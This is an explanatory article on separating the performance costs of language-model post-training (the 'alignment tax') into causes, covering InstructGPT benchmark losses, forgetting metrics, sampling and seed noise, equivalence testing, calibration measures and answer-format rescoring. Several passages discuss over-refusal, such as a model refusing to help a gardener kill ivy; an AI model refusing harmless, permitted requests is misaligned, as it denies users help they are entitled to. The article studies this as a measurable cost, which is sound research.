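# Decomposing the Performance Costs of Post-Training into Separable Causes

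## Post-training and the losses blamed on it

Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers first train a network on trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) to predict the next token, which produces a base model. They then train it further, on much less data, to answer questions, follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. Users mostly benefit from this second step, but it can also weaken some of the model's earlier abilities, make it refuse harmless requests, or make its confidence a less reliable guide to whether it is right. Decomposing these losses means finding out how much of each comes from which part of the training.

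### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then continues with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and calendar trivia, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, responds to the same words with two sentences about George W. Bush and stops.

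Models usually go through mid-training before post-training proper. Mid-training is a late phase of pretraining that still trains the model to predict the next token, but on a smaller, selected mix of data. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition. They define it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that blends specialised material such as code, mathematics or instructions with ordinary pretraining text.

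"Base model" usually means the model that comes out of mid-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute released all the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). The developers pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-trained them on 100 billion more, deliberately including instruction data and reasoning traces. The Olmo 3 base model has therefore already had some training as an assistant, and a comparison that starts from it misses whatever that training changed.

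Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It raises the probability of each token in a set of example responses. SFT uses the same loss function as pretraining, but Lambert explains that developers exclude the user's prompt from the loss so that the model learns to write answers and not questions.

Preference training follows, in one of two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point:

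$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the output probabilities of $\pi$ have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and a larger $\beta$ keeps them closer together. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of responses, without a reward model, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A model can therefore meet the objective by making the rejected response very unlikely without making the preferred one more likely.

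Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually comes last. It trains the model to maximise how often its output passes an automated check, such as a checker for mathematical answers or a set of software tests.

Tülu 3 went through SFT on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, then RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. The Olmo 3 assistants were trained in the same order. Many of the newest recipes no longer follow a single sequence of stages. Lambert describes a pattern that spread in 2026, in which a developer trains several specialist models from the same starting point, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning. The specialists then serve as teachers for one final model, which learns from their feedback on its own responses. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has nine such specialists. Finding which stage caused a loss in a model like this also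 requires finding which specialist was involved.

### Three kinds of cost

Capability loss is a drop in performance on tasks the model could do before a training step. For example, the earlier checkpoint might translate a French recipe into English correctly, while the later one gets the quantities wrong.

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. For example, a gardener asks how to kill ivy on a wall, and the model answers that it cannot help with killing.

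Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For example, before post-training, a model might be right on 70% of the quiz questions it answers with 70% confidence. Afterwards, it might still be right on 70% of those questions but answer them with 95% confidence. Its accuracy has not changed, but its confidence is now a worse guide to which answers a person should double-check. OpenAI reported a deterioration of this kind in GPT-4 in 2023.

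One kind of performance loss can easily look like another in a benchmark score. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge in 26 models, followed a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model through its training stages. Refusals of sensitive questions rose at each stage, from the base model through SFT and DPO to the final version, while accuracy on the questions it answered went up. A benchmark that counts every refusal as a wrong answer could have recorded this as lost knowledge. The evidence that the knowledge was intact is a little weaker than it looks, because the model answered a different set of questions at each stage, perhaps an easier one.

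### The alignment tax

The common name for such costs is the "alignment tax". In its wide sense the tax covers any extra cost of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* includes the costs of development and research in its definition. Work on post-training mostly uses a narrower sense, a benchmark score before minus the score after. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

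$$\Delta_{\mathrm{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{safe}})$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a general set of tests, $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ the weights before alignment and $\theta_{\mathrm{safe}}$ the weights after it. A positive number is a loss.

The narrow sense goes back to InstructGPT, the model family with which OpenAI established the sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) found that people much preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of its base model, GPT-3, but that reinforcement learning had lowered its scores on several public benchmarks. These included SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension (DROP with some arithmetic), HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, and translation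 from French to English. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) said this matters in practice because developers are less likely to adopt alignment methods that make models worse at tasks people want done.

The remedy was to keep some pretraining going during reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the objective,

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

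which rewards the model for still assigning high probability to text from GPT-3's original training data. They used eight pretraining examples for every episode of reinforcement learning. The scores below are for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm, "few-shot" means that the prompt contained worked examples, and "zero-shot" means that it contained none.

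| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, few-shot (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |

The remedy worked well on SQuAD and HellaSwag, less well on translation, and hardly at all on DROP when the prompt had no worked examples. Human raters liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without it.

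The table does not reliably show which training stage caused each drop. On DROP, the stage at which the loss appears depends on the prompt. With worked examples, the SFT model loses nothing and the whole drop appears at PPO, but without them, nearly 12 of the 14 lost points are already gone at SFT. The columns are also not successive checkpoints of one model. The SFT model in the table trained for 16 epochs (passes through the data), whereas the PPO models started from a separate SFT run of two epochs with 10% pretraining data mixed in.

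The original alignment tax covered neither over-refusal nor calibration. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in training, and their models mostly followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. OpenAI listed reliable refusal as an open research problem. While testing for bias, the researchers noted that the instructed models seemed more certain of their outputs, whether or not those outputs were stereotyped. The concept of an alignment tax developed around benchmark scores and does not fit either problem well.

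A single number for the alignment tax is useful as a warning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to stop reinforcement learning once the tax passes a threshold, typically a regression of 2 to 5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. But the number can't be used to identify the cause of a loss, partly because researchers measure from different starting points. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) averages over several benchmarks and measures from the reference model, the one that enters preference training, so its figure excludes any damage from an earlier SFT stage. Sun and colleagues define their starting point as a pretrained model, but their experiments use the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been through their makers' post-training.

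Averages also hide how much the losses vary between tasks. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, applied a form of DPO to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been through SFT, using eight random seeds. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting fields from financial filings, 3.52 points at writing structured tool calls, and 30 points at sorting queries into five categories. The mean drop of about 11 points describes none of the three tasks. Even within one task, gains can cancel losses, so a model that loses a hundred right answers and gains a hundred others shows no net change in accuracy. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counts the questions a model got right before post-training and wrong after it separately from those it got wrong before and right after.

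Part of a measured loss may come from how answers are scored rather than from a loss of ability. At an intermediate point in Yuan's runs, extraction accuracy was 62% under a strict scorer but 99% under one that accepted "1" for "Item 1".

Even if the tests are sound and the fall is real, the score compares two whole recipes, and many differences between them could produce the same number. Yuan's training combined a preference objective with an extra SFT term that kept the preferred responses likely. More than 96% of the growth in the gap between preferred and rejected responses came from making the rejected ones less likely, which is an obvious possible cause of the 30-point fall. Yuan doesn't attribute the fall to it, because no run left out the SFT term. Sun and colleagues, whose own method targets conflict between the safety updates and older abilities, also list data curation, a badly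 specified objective, refusal calibration, optimizer settings and sensitive benchmarks as possible contributors.

### Components, causes and separability

A component is any part of a recipe that a developer can change separately. The candidates for blame fall into a few kinds, of which distance, the last below, is a slightly odd member:

- A whole stage, such as SFT or RLVR.
- A data source within a stage. A source can itself bundle several things together. Most of Yuan's preference pairs set a long analytical answer against a shortened copy without its numbers and dates, so the model could learn a lesson about style, about content, or about both.
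- The objective, such as DPO with or without an added SFT term.
- The amount of training. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of reinforcement learning on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, its SQuAD and DROP scores slid from above GPT-3's to slightly below. Amounts have grown since. InstructGPT's post-training took less than 2% of the compute of pretraining, while Lambert puts the share at about 5% for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025.
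- The distance the model has moved from its starting point. Nobody sets this directly. It results from the data, the objective and the amount of training, though a KL penalty can restrain it.

InstructGPT provided an early test of whether distance from the starting model explains the losses. Ouyang and colleagues raised the KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model to 100 times its default, measuring from GPT-3 itself, and the benchmark losses persisted. Mixing in pretraining data did remove them at that size. This is only modest evidence against distance as the full explanation, because the penalty applied to responses to customers' prompts, and a model can stay close to its starting point on those while drifting on reading-comprehension passages.

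The success of the pretraining mix also does not show what caused the damage, since practice on old material would probably help against many kinds of forgetting. Calling a component a cause of a performance loss means that changing that component, while holding the rest of the recipe fixed, would change the loss. Finding the checkpoint at which a loss first appears is a weaker result. It narrows the search to a stage, but does not show which component of that stage was responsible, or whether the same stage would have done harm from a different starting point.

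Separability asks for more again. Write $C(S)$ for the cost of a recipe containing the set of components $S$. The effect of adding component $i$ is

$$C(S \cup \{i\}) - C(S)$$

and the causes are separable if this difference is the same for every $S$, that is, if the effects add up whatever else is in the recipe. Say that a batch of safety examples costs two points on a mathematics test and DPO costs three. If the two are separable, they cost five points together, and dropping the safety examples gives back two points with or without DPO. A developer could then repair one component at a time and carry the estimate over to the next model. If they are not separable, "DPO costs three points" is a fact about one recipe.

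Three papers give reason to doubt that the condition holds in general. Liu and colleagues, training models of up to a billion parameters, found that the best share of code in mid-training was high when the code was introduced early and lower when it was introduced late, so neither setting has an effect independent of the other. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) cites work in which forgetting under successive rounds of DPO depended on the order of the rounds. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Continual Learning in Transition*, conclude that forgetting should be measured over the whole post-training pipeline rather than at any single step.

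Some components of post-training may do so little harm that there is little to separate. Lambert cites Tülu 3, which kept its abilities across a broad range of tasks after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. It could also be that only some losses are separable, or that they are only roughly separable, with each component's effect varying between recipes by less than the size of the effect itself. Evidence is needed on how close the components' effects on capability, refusal and calibration are to additive, and across how wide a range of recipes.

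## Measuring a loss accurately enough to explain it

To test whether the effects of two components are additive, an investigator must compare differences of a few points. With safety examples and DPO, for example, the investigator must distinguish a combined loss of five points from one of seven. A single before-and-after comparison on one benchmark is usually too noisy for that, and the average score leaves out much of what changed.

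### Losses hidden behind gains

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured how many losses can be hidden by gains on other problems when developers compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run. Two compressed versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 school mathematics problems, but on 9.1% of the problems the first version was right and the second wrong, and on 8.5% the reverse was true. Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. Gains and losses cancel in the same way in post-training.

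Harmon applies the same idea to post-training. Let $a_i^{\text{pre}}$ and $a_i^{\text{post}}$ be 1 if the model gets question $i$ right before and after training, and 0 otherwise. Forgetting $F$ is the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer $BT$ the share that go from wrong to right:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=0\}, \qquad BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}$$

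The change in accuracy is $BT - F$.

On multiple-choice tests, some of these flips are luck. Harmon assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the $k$ options. Wrong guesses are then $k-1$ times as common as lucky ones, which means that at accuracy $a$ the model gets $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the questions right by luck. Multiplying the lucky share before training by the share of wrong answers after it gives the forgetting to expect from chance, which Harmon subtracts:

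$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}), \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0)$$

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with $F$ at 10 points. The lucky share before training is 0.20/3, or 6.7%, and 30% of the answers are wrong afterwards, so $F_{\text{chance}}$ is 2 points and $F_{\text{true}}$ is 8. (Harmon's published text gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

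The correction is probably too small. Multiplying the two shares assumes that a question the model guessed before training is no more likely than any other to be wrong afterwards. But a model that guessed at a question before training will often still be guessing afterwards. If all the guessed questions stayed unknown and the model guessed afresh, three-quarters of the 6.7% would turn wrong, and luck would account for 5 points of forgetting instead of 2. On the other hand, a model that always picks option A when unsure would produce fewer flips than random guessing. Harmon checked the metric against a stricter count, which includes only questions on which two runs agreed both before and after training. The two measures were highly correlated across tests, which is better evidence of where forgetting is worst than of its exact size.

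A low $F$ can also mean that the model had little to forget. Under the same assumptions, a model scoring 40% on a four-option test answers only 20% of the questions correctly without guessing, since $(k a_{\text{pre}} - 1)/(k-1) = 0.2$, so it can't forget more than that. Harmon reports this maximum alongside the measured forgetting, which was mostly low to moderate across nearly 30 pairs of models.

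### Sampling error

Any benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and a different sample would give a somewhat different loss. Take a test of 1,000 questions with $F$ at 10% and $BT$ at 6%, so that accuracy falls by 4 points. Each question contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the change, and the standard error of the average is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{F + BT - (F-BT)^2}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 - 0.0016}{1000}} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

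The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 6.5 points to one of about 1.5. The model has almost certainly got worse.

Someone who has only the two accuracies, say 60% and 56%, cannot do this calculation. They have to treat the scores as coming from separate sets of questions, and near 58% accuracy that gives

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.58 \times 0.42}{1000}} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

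The interval now runs from a loss of 8.3 points to a gain of 0.3, so the same loss is no longer distinguishable from zero. The paired comparison is more precise because hard questions are mostly hard for both checkpoints, and subtracting their scores on each question removes that shared difficulty.

Part of the remaining noise comes from the model. Asked the same question twice, it may give different answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this "prediction noise" from the "data noise" that comes from the choice of questions:

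$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

Here $A$ is the score on question $x$ and $\epsilon$ is the randomness in the answer. The first term is data noise and the second is prediction noise. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the prediction noise, which Wang found is typically the larger of the two in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of models near 50% accuracy needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance at the 5% level. Pairing reduces the required gap to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

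Prediction noise also inflates $F$ and $BT$. If a model solves a problem half the time, two attempts, even with no training in between, will go from right to wrong in a quarter of cases and from wrong to right in another quarter. A simple control is to score the earlier checkpoint twice and count the flips. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test that compares two samples from the same model.

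These formulas assume the questions are independent, but often they are not. Models tend to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives standard errors that allow for these clusters. Clustering can matter a lot. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the true figure were twice the 1.3 points above, the four-point loss would no longer be clear.

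### Differences between training runs

Testing on more questions measures one trained model more accurately, but training again with the same recipe can produce a noticeably different model. The random seed sets, among other things, the order of the data and the starting values of any added weights. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek and trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. They had already built five more datasets to try to raise the score, and every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst of these runs.

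The low run lost about 20 points on logic questions and left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. That looks more like an occasional failure than evenly spread variation between runs. The standard deviation across the three runs was 4.4 points. By the usual formula, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. These estimates are rough because the standard deviation comes from only three runs, one of them an outlier.

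Seed variation also differs greatly between recipes and tasks. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), three runs of a plain SFT recipe all scored between 52.0% and 52.2% on held-out trivia questions. In Yuan's eight DPO runs, which all started from the same checkpoint, the loss at sorting queries ranged from 17 to 45 points, while the change at extracting fields from filings ranged from a loss of 3.75 points to a gain of 2.5. Two people who each trained this model once could therefore have published losses of 17 and 45 points for the same recipe and task.

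Interactions are even harder to measure. An interaction is the loss with both components, minus the loss with each one alone, plus the loss with neither, so measuring it requires four recipes. If the standard deviation between seeds is $\sigma$ and each recipe gets $n$ independent runs, the standard error of the interaction is $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With the standard deviation of 2.3 points that Yuan observed on extraction, reducing the standard error to one point would take about 21 runs of each recipe, or 84 in total, which few post-training budgets allow.

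### Showing that nothing was lost

To claim that post-training caused "no loss", an investigator needs an equivalence test. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small enough test will miss almost any loss. The investigator first declares a margin $m$, the largest change they would regard as unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests (TOST), one to rule out a loss of $m$ or more and the other to rule out a gain of $m$ or more. With each test at the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$.

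Singh gives the number of questions this takes:

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

where $p_d$ is the share of questions on which the two models differ, $F + BT$, and the $z$ values are 1.645 and 0.842 for the 5% level and an 80% chance of success. If 16% of answers flip, as in the example above, showing equivalence within 2 points takes about 2,470 questions. Within 5 points it takes about 400. Both figures assume that the true difference is zero, and any real difference raises them. Developers rarely meet this standard. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had declared a numerical margin in advance.

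Yuan used the method on the eight DPO runs, with 160 questions for each of the three tasks. Yuan fixed the margin at 5 points before training six of the eight seeds. Equivalence required that the 90% intervals across seeds and across questions both fall within the margin, and that at least seven of the eight seeds individually do so.

| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval, seeds | 90% interval, questions | Seeds within 5 points | Result |
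|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 | Equivalent |
| JSON tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 | Equivalence not shown |
| Routing (sorting queries) | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 | Not equivalent |

The JSON result shows why both intervals are needed. Both exclude zero, so the loss is real, but only the interval across seeds fits inside the margin. The interval across questions extends beyond it because the losses were concentrated on a few questions. The eight runs lost 45 answers in total, on only 17 distinct questions, and five of those questions accounted for 28 of the losses. A different set of 160 questions might have contained more or fewer vulnerable questions.

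The choice of margin matters as much as the test. Yuan describes the 5-point margin as a judgement, and it is generous for a model that starts near 99%. The JSON loss of 3.52 points is smaller than that margin, but it raised the error rate from 1.25% to 4.77%, nearly four times as many bad tool calls. A developer building an agent that makes thousands of calls might well want a margin of one point, which would take far more than 160 questions to test.

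Yuan also found that numerical precision can change the apparent explanation of a loss. DPO's reward margin (unrelated to the equivalence margin) measures how much more training has favoured the preferred responses over the rejected ones, relative to the starting model. Yuan quantized (compressed) the model's main weights to 4 bits, trained a set of added weights on top of them, then measured the margin again with the same added weights on the unquantized model. The two margins differed by a factor of up to 3.4, depending on the data. For preference pairs about writing style, the average margin was 8.1 at 4 bits and 2.5 on the unquantized model. For pairs about choosing the right tool, it was 4.9 and 4.0. If the margin is used to rank how strongly the model learned from each data source, style comes first at 4 bits, but tool choice comes first on the unquantized model. Yuan measured accuracy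 only at 4 bits, so the losses might also look different on the unquantized model.

### Measuring refusals and confidence

The basic measure of over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. It has to be read alongside the refusal rate on harmful prompts. Suppose refusals of harmless prompts rise from 2% to 8%. If refusals of harmful prompts rise from 70% to 95% over the same stage, the model has become more cautious overall, and a developer may accept the trade. If they stay at 70%, the model has become worse at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones. These two patterns probably have different causes, and the refusal rate on harmless prompts alone can't distinguish them.

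The harmless prompts have to be ones a model might plausibly refuse. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for side effects of post-training, measures willingness to answer harmless prompts, unsafe prompts, and prompts missing information the task needs. Its harmless prompts are school mathematics problems, which rarely resemble anything dangerous, so a model that had started refusing to help gardeners kill ivy could still pass.

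For calibration, the usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The investigator groups answers into bins by the model's confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at a confidence of 0.9, of which 42 are right, and 40 at 0.6, of which 24 are right. Accuracy is 0.70 in the first bin, a gap of 0.20, and 0.60 in the second, with no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

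ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If 36 of the 40 less confident answers had been right, the model would be overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and its ECE would be 0.24. With all 100 answers in a single bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.78, so ECE would be zero. A before-and-after comparison should therefore use the same bins. It should also measure confidence the same way each time, either from the model's token probabilities or by prompting the model to state it.

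A low ECE does not mean that confidence is useful. A model that is right 66% of the time and always reports 66% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence gives no hint about which answers to check. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the first two-bin example, the AUROC is only about 0.55. Relabelling every 0.9 as 0.7 would reduce the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the answers would still be ranked in the same order.

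This difference helps in looking for causes. If ECE worsens while AUROC stays steady, training has probably shifted the model's scale of confidence, which a developer can often correct afterwards. A fall in AUROC means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well, and rescaling can't fix that. Results also vary with the seed, though perhaps not always by much. AUROC ranged from 0.619 to 0.635 across the three plain SFT runs in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, and from 0.770 to 0.790 across four runs of a different recipe.

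### What accuracy leaves out

CapTrack measures much more than refusals. Thede and colleagues combined 28 existing benchmarks and sorted the measures into three groups: what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions such as keeping to a format or remembering an earlier commitment. They tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with up to 80 billion parameters, before and after further training on general data mixed with legal or medical data.

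An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the legal data looked unharmed on the usual tests. It gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% on a test of instruction following. But its accuracy fell by 16.4% on a multilingual test, which many developers would not have run. Other changes don't show up in accuracy. The figures below are family averages after SFT on the legal data, as percentages of the original model's score.

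| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the information an answer should contain | −0.9 | −14.1 | −18.5 |
| Length and detail of answers | −3.4 | −35.8 | −39.3 |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −6.9 | −41.3 | −46.5 |

Scores for knowledge and skills fell by only 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma. Llama also became 16.6% worse at keeping track of a conversation over several turns. On prompts with missing information, willingness to attempt an answer fell by 17.5% for Llama and 54.9% for Gemma.

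DPO did much less damage than SFT on average. When Thede and colleagues matched the training conditions to rule out the data as the reason, average scores still fell by only 2.7% under DPO, compared with 12.7% under SFT. However, Llama models refused unsafe requests 7.1% less often after DPO.

Not all of these changes are losses. Some users prefer short answers without bullet points, and declining to answer an incomplete question can be the right response. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drift is a trade-off that depends on the application. But according to the coverage figures, the shorter answers from Llama and Gemma also left out things they should have included, which makes the shortening look more like a real loss.

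CapTrack uses language models as judges for 14 of its 52 metrics. Thede and colleagues compared ten judges and found that the measured changes had an average standard deviation of only 1.1 points across judges. They evaluated every model three times with different seeds, which reduces prediction noise but not the differences between training runs. Training seeds probably can't explain falls of 35 to 55%, but the 4.3% drop in the verbosity of the 80-billion-parameter model's answers could disappear in a second training run.

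## Checking whether an ability was lost or only expressed differently

A fall in accuracy that is too large to be noise can still leave the ability itself untouched. Suppose a model got a chemistry question right before post-training, and an automated scorer marks its answer wrong afterwards. The model may have forgotten the chemistry, but there are other possibilities:

- It gave the right answer in a form the scorer misses, such as "the answer is B" when the scorer only looks for a letter inside a LaTeX box (`\boxed{B}`).
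- The evaluation used the wrong chat template, the set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.
- The model ran out of tokens before it reached an answer.
- It refused, and the scorer counted the refusal as an error.
- It took the prompt for a different task, and explained the question instead of answering it.

Losing an ability and expressing it differently have different causes. An investigator could retrain a model several times to find out what destroyed its chemistry ability when only its punctuation had changed. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work. An investigator can first read the answers that changed and rescore them with a more tolerant program, neither of which needs new outputs from the model. The next steps are to try other prompts, then to add worked examples to the prompt, and finally to retrain the model a little.

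### Reading and rescoring the answers

Harmon read some of the models' answers to see what caused the measured forgetting. When asked who was president of the US, a model trained further on code might reply and then continue into a program that contained the answer. The OpenCodeReasoner models, which showed consistently high forgetting, sometimes gave a number when the test required the letter of an option. Harmon suspects that weaker instruction following explains much of their measured loss, and warns that the result depends heavily on how the answer is extracted. Reading samples shows that such failures happen, but measuring how much of the loss they account for requires rescoring all the answers.

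Accuracy is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{accuracy} = q \times u$$

where $q$ is the share of responses in which the scoring program finds an answer, and $u$ is the share of those answers that are right. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gives a case in which nearly everything happened in $q$. Lyu compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained by RLVR, on 100 multiple-choice questions, and scored the same outputs with five programs.

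| Scoring program | Where it looks for the answer | Change after RLVR (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu's own | In a box or stated in the text | −19 |
| simple-evals | After "Answer:" | −19 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | In a box or as a letter in the text | −16 |
| MATH | In a box only | 0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | In a box, otherwise the first character of the response | +5 |

The MATH program shows no change because it finds no answers from either model. Lyu's program found an answer in 80 of the original model's responses, of which 73.8% were right, and in 53 of the trained model's, of which 75.5% were right. The whole 19-point loss therefore comes from answers the program missed, and Lyu concludes that the model lost no capability.

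That conclusion is a little too strong. With so few answers, the 1.7-point difference has a standard error of nearly 8 points, so a real loss of 10 points would be hard to rule out. The two percentages are also based on different questions. A fairer test would use only questions where the program can read both models' answers, or have a person read the answers the program can't.

A change in answer format can also reflect a real loss of a different ability, that of following format instructions. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with rewards for boxed answers, then asked it to put its answer after four hash signs. Before training, 95% of its responses did so. Afterwards, the share fell to between 21% and 60% in four of five training runs and rose slightly in the fifth. Nearly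 all the responses that ignored the request used a box. Scoring that accepts either format would correctly avoid counting these as arithmetic failures, but software that reads the text after the hash signs would still fail. Thede and colleagues handle this well by separately scoring how often a model's output fits a required format.

Refusals and unfinished answers need their own categories too. Unfinished answers matter most for reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before answering. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the reasoning models they started from, on physics and mathematics problems. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from changes in how often the models finished, and the rest from changes in how often finished answers were right.

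Most of these changes were gains, but the same effect can produce a loss. Yang also looked at Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, whose starting model finished 98% of its answers within 2,000 tokens. The trained model wrote longer answers and finished only 65% within that limit. Its accuracy on finished answers would have had to rise by half to keep its score the same. An easy check is to raise the token limit for both models. If the gap in scores closes, the trained model has become slower or wordier but can still do the task. Even then, it is worse for a developer who has to keep answers short.

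### Prompts, templates and worked examples

If the loss remains after rescoring, the next step is to give each checkpoint a prompt that suits it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 base models improved by about 60% on mathematics questions when the chat template was left out. A mismatched template can make a base model look as if it can't reason, and reinforcement learning then seems to add an ability the model already had. Conversely, a post-trained model can seem to have lost an ability it still has when it gets a prompt written for its base model.

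Studies often give a base model and its trained version the same prompt. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) did this for fairness, but a trained model has usually been trained on that prompt, while its base model may never have seen it. The paper's best-known result, that base models solve more problems than their trained versions when both get many attempts, is fairly safe from this objection because a poor prompt would have hurt the base model. The objection is more serious for claims that training added an ability.

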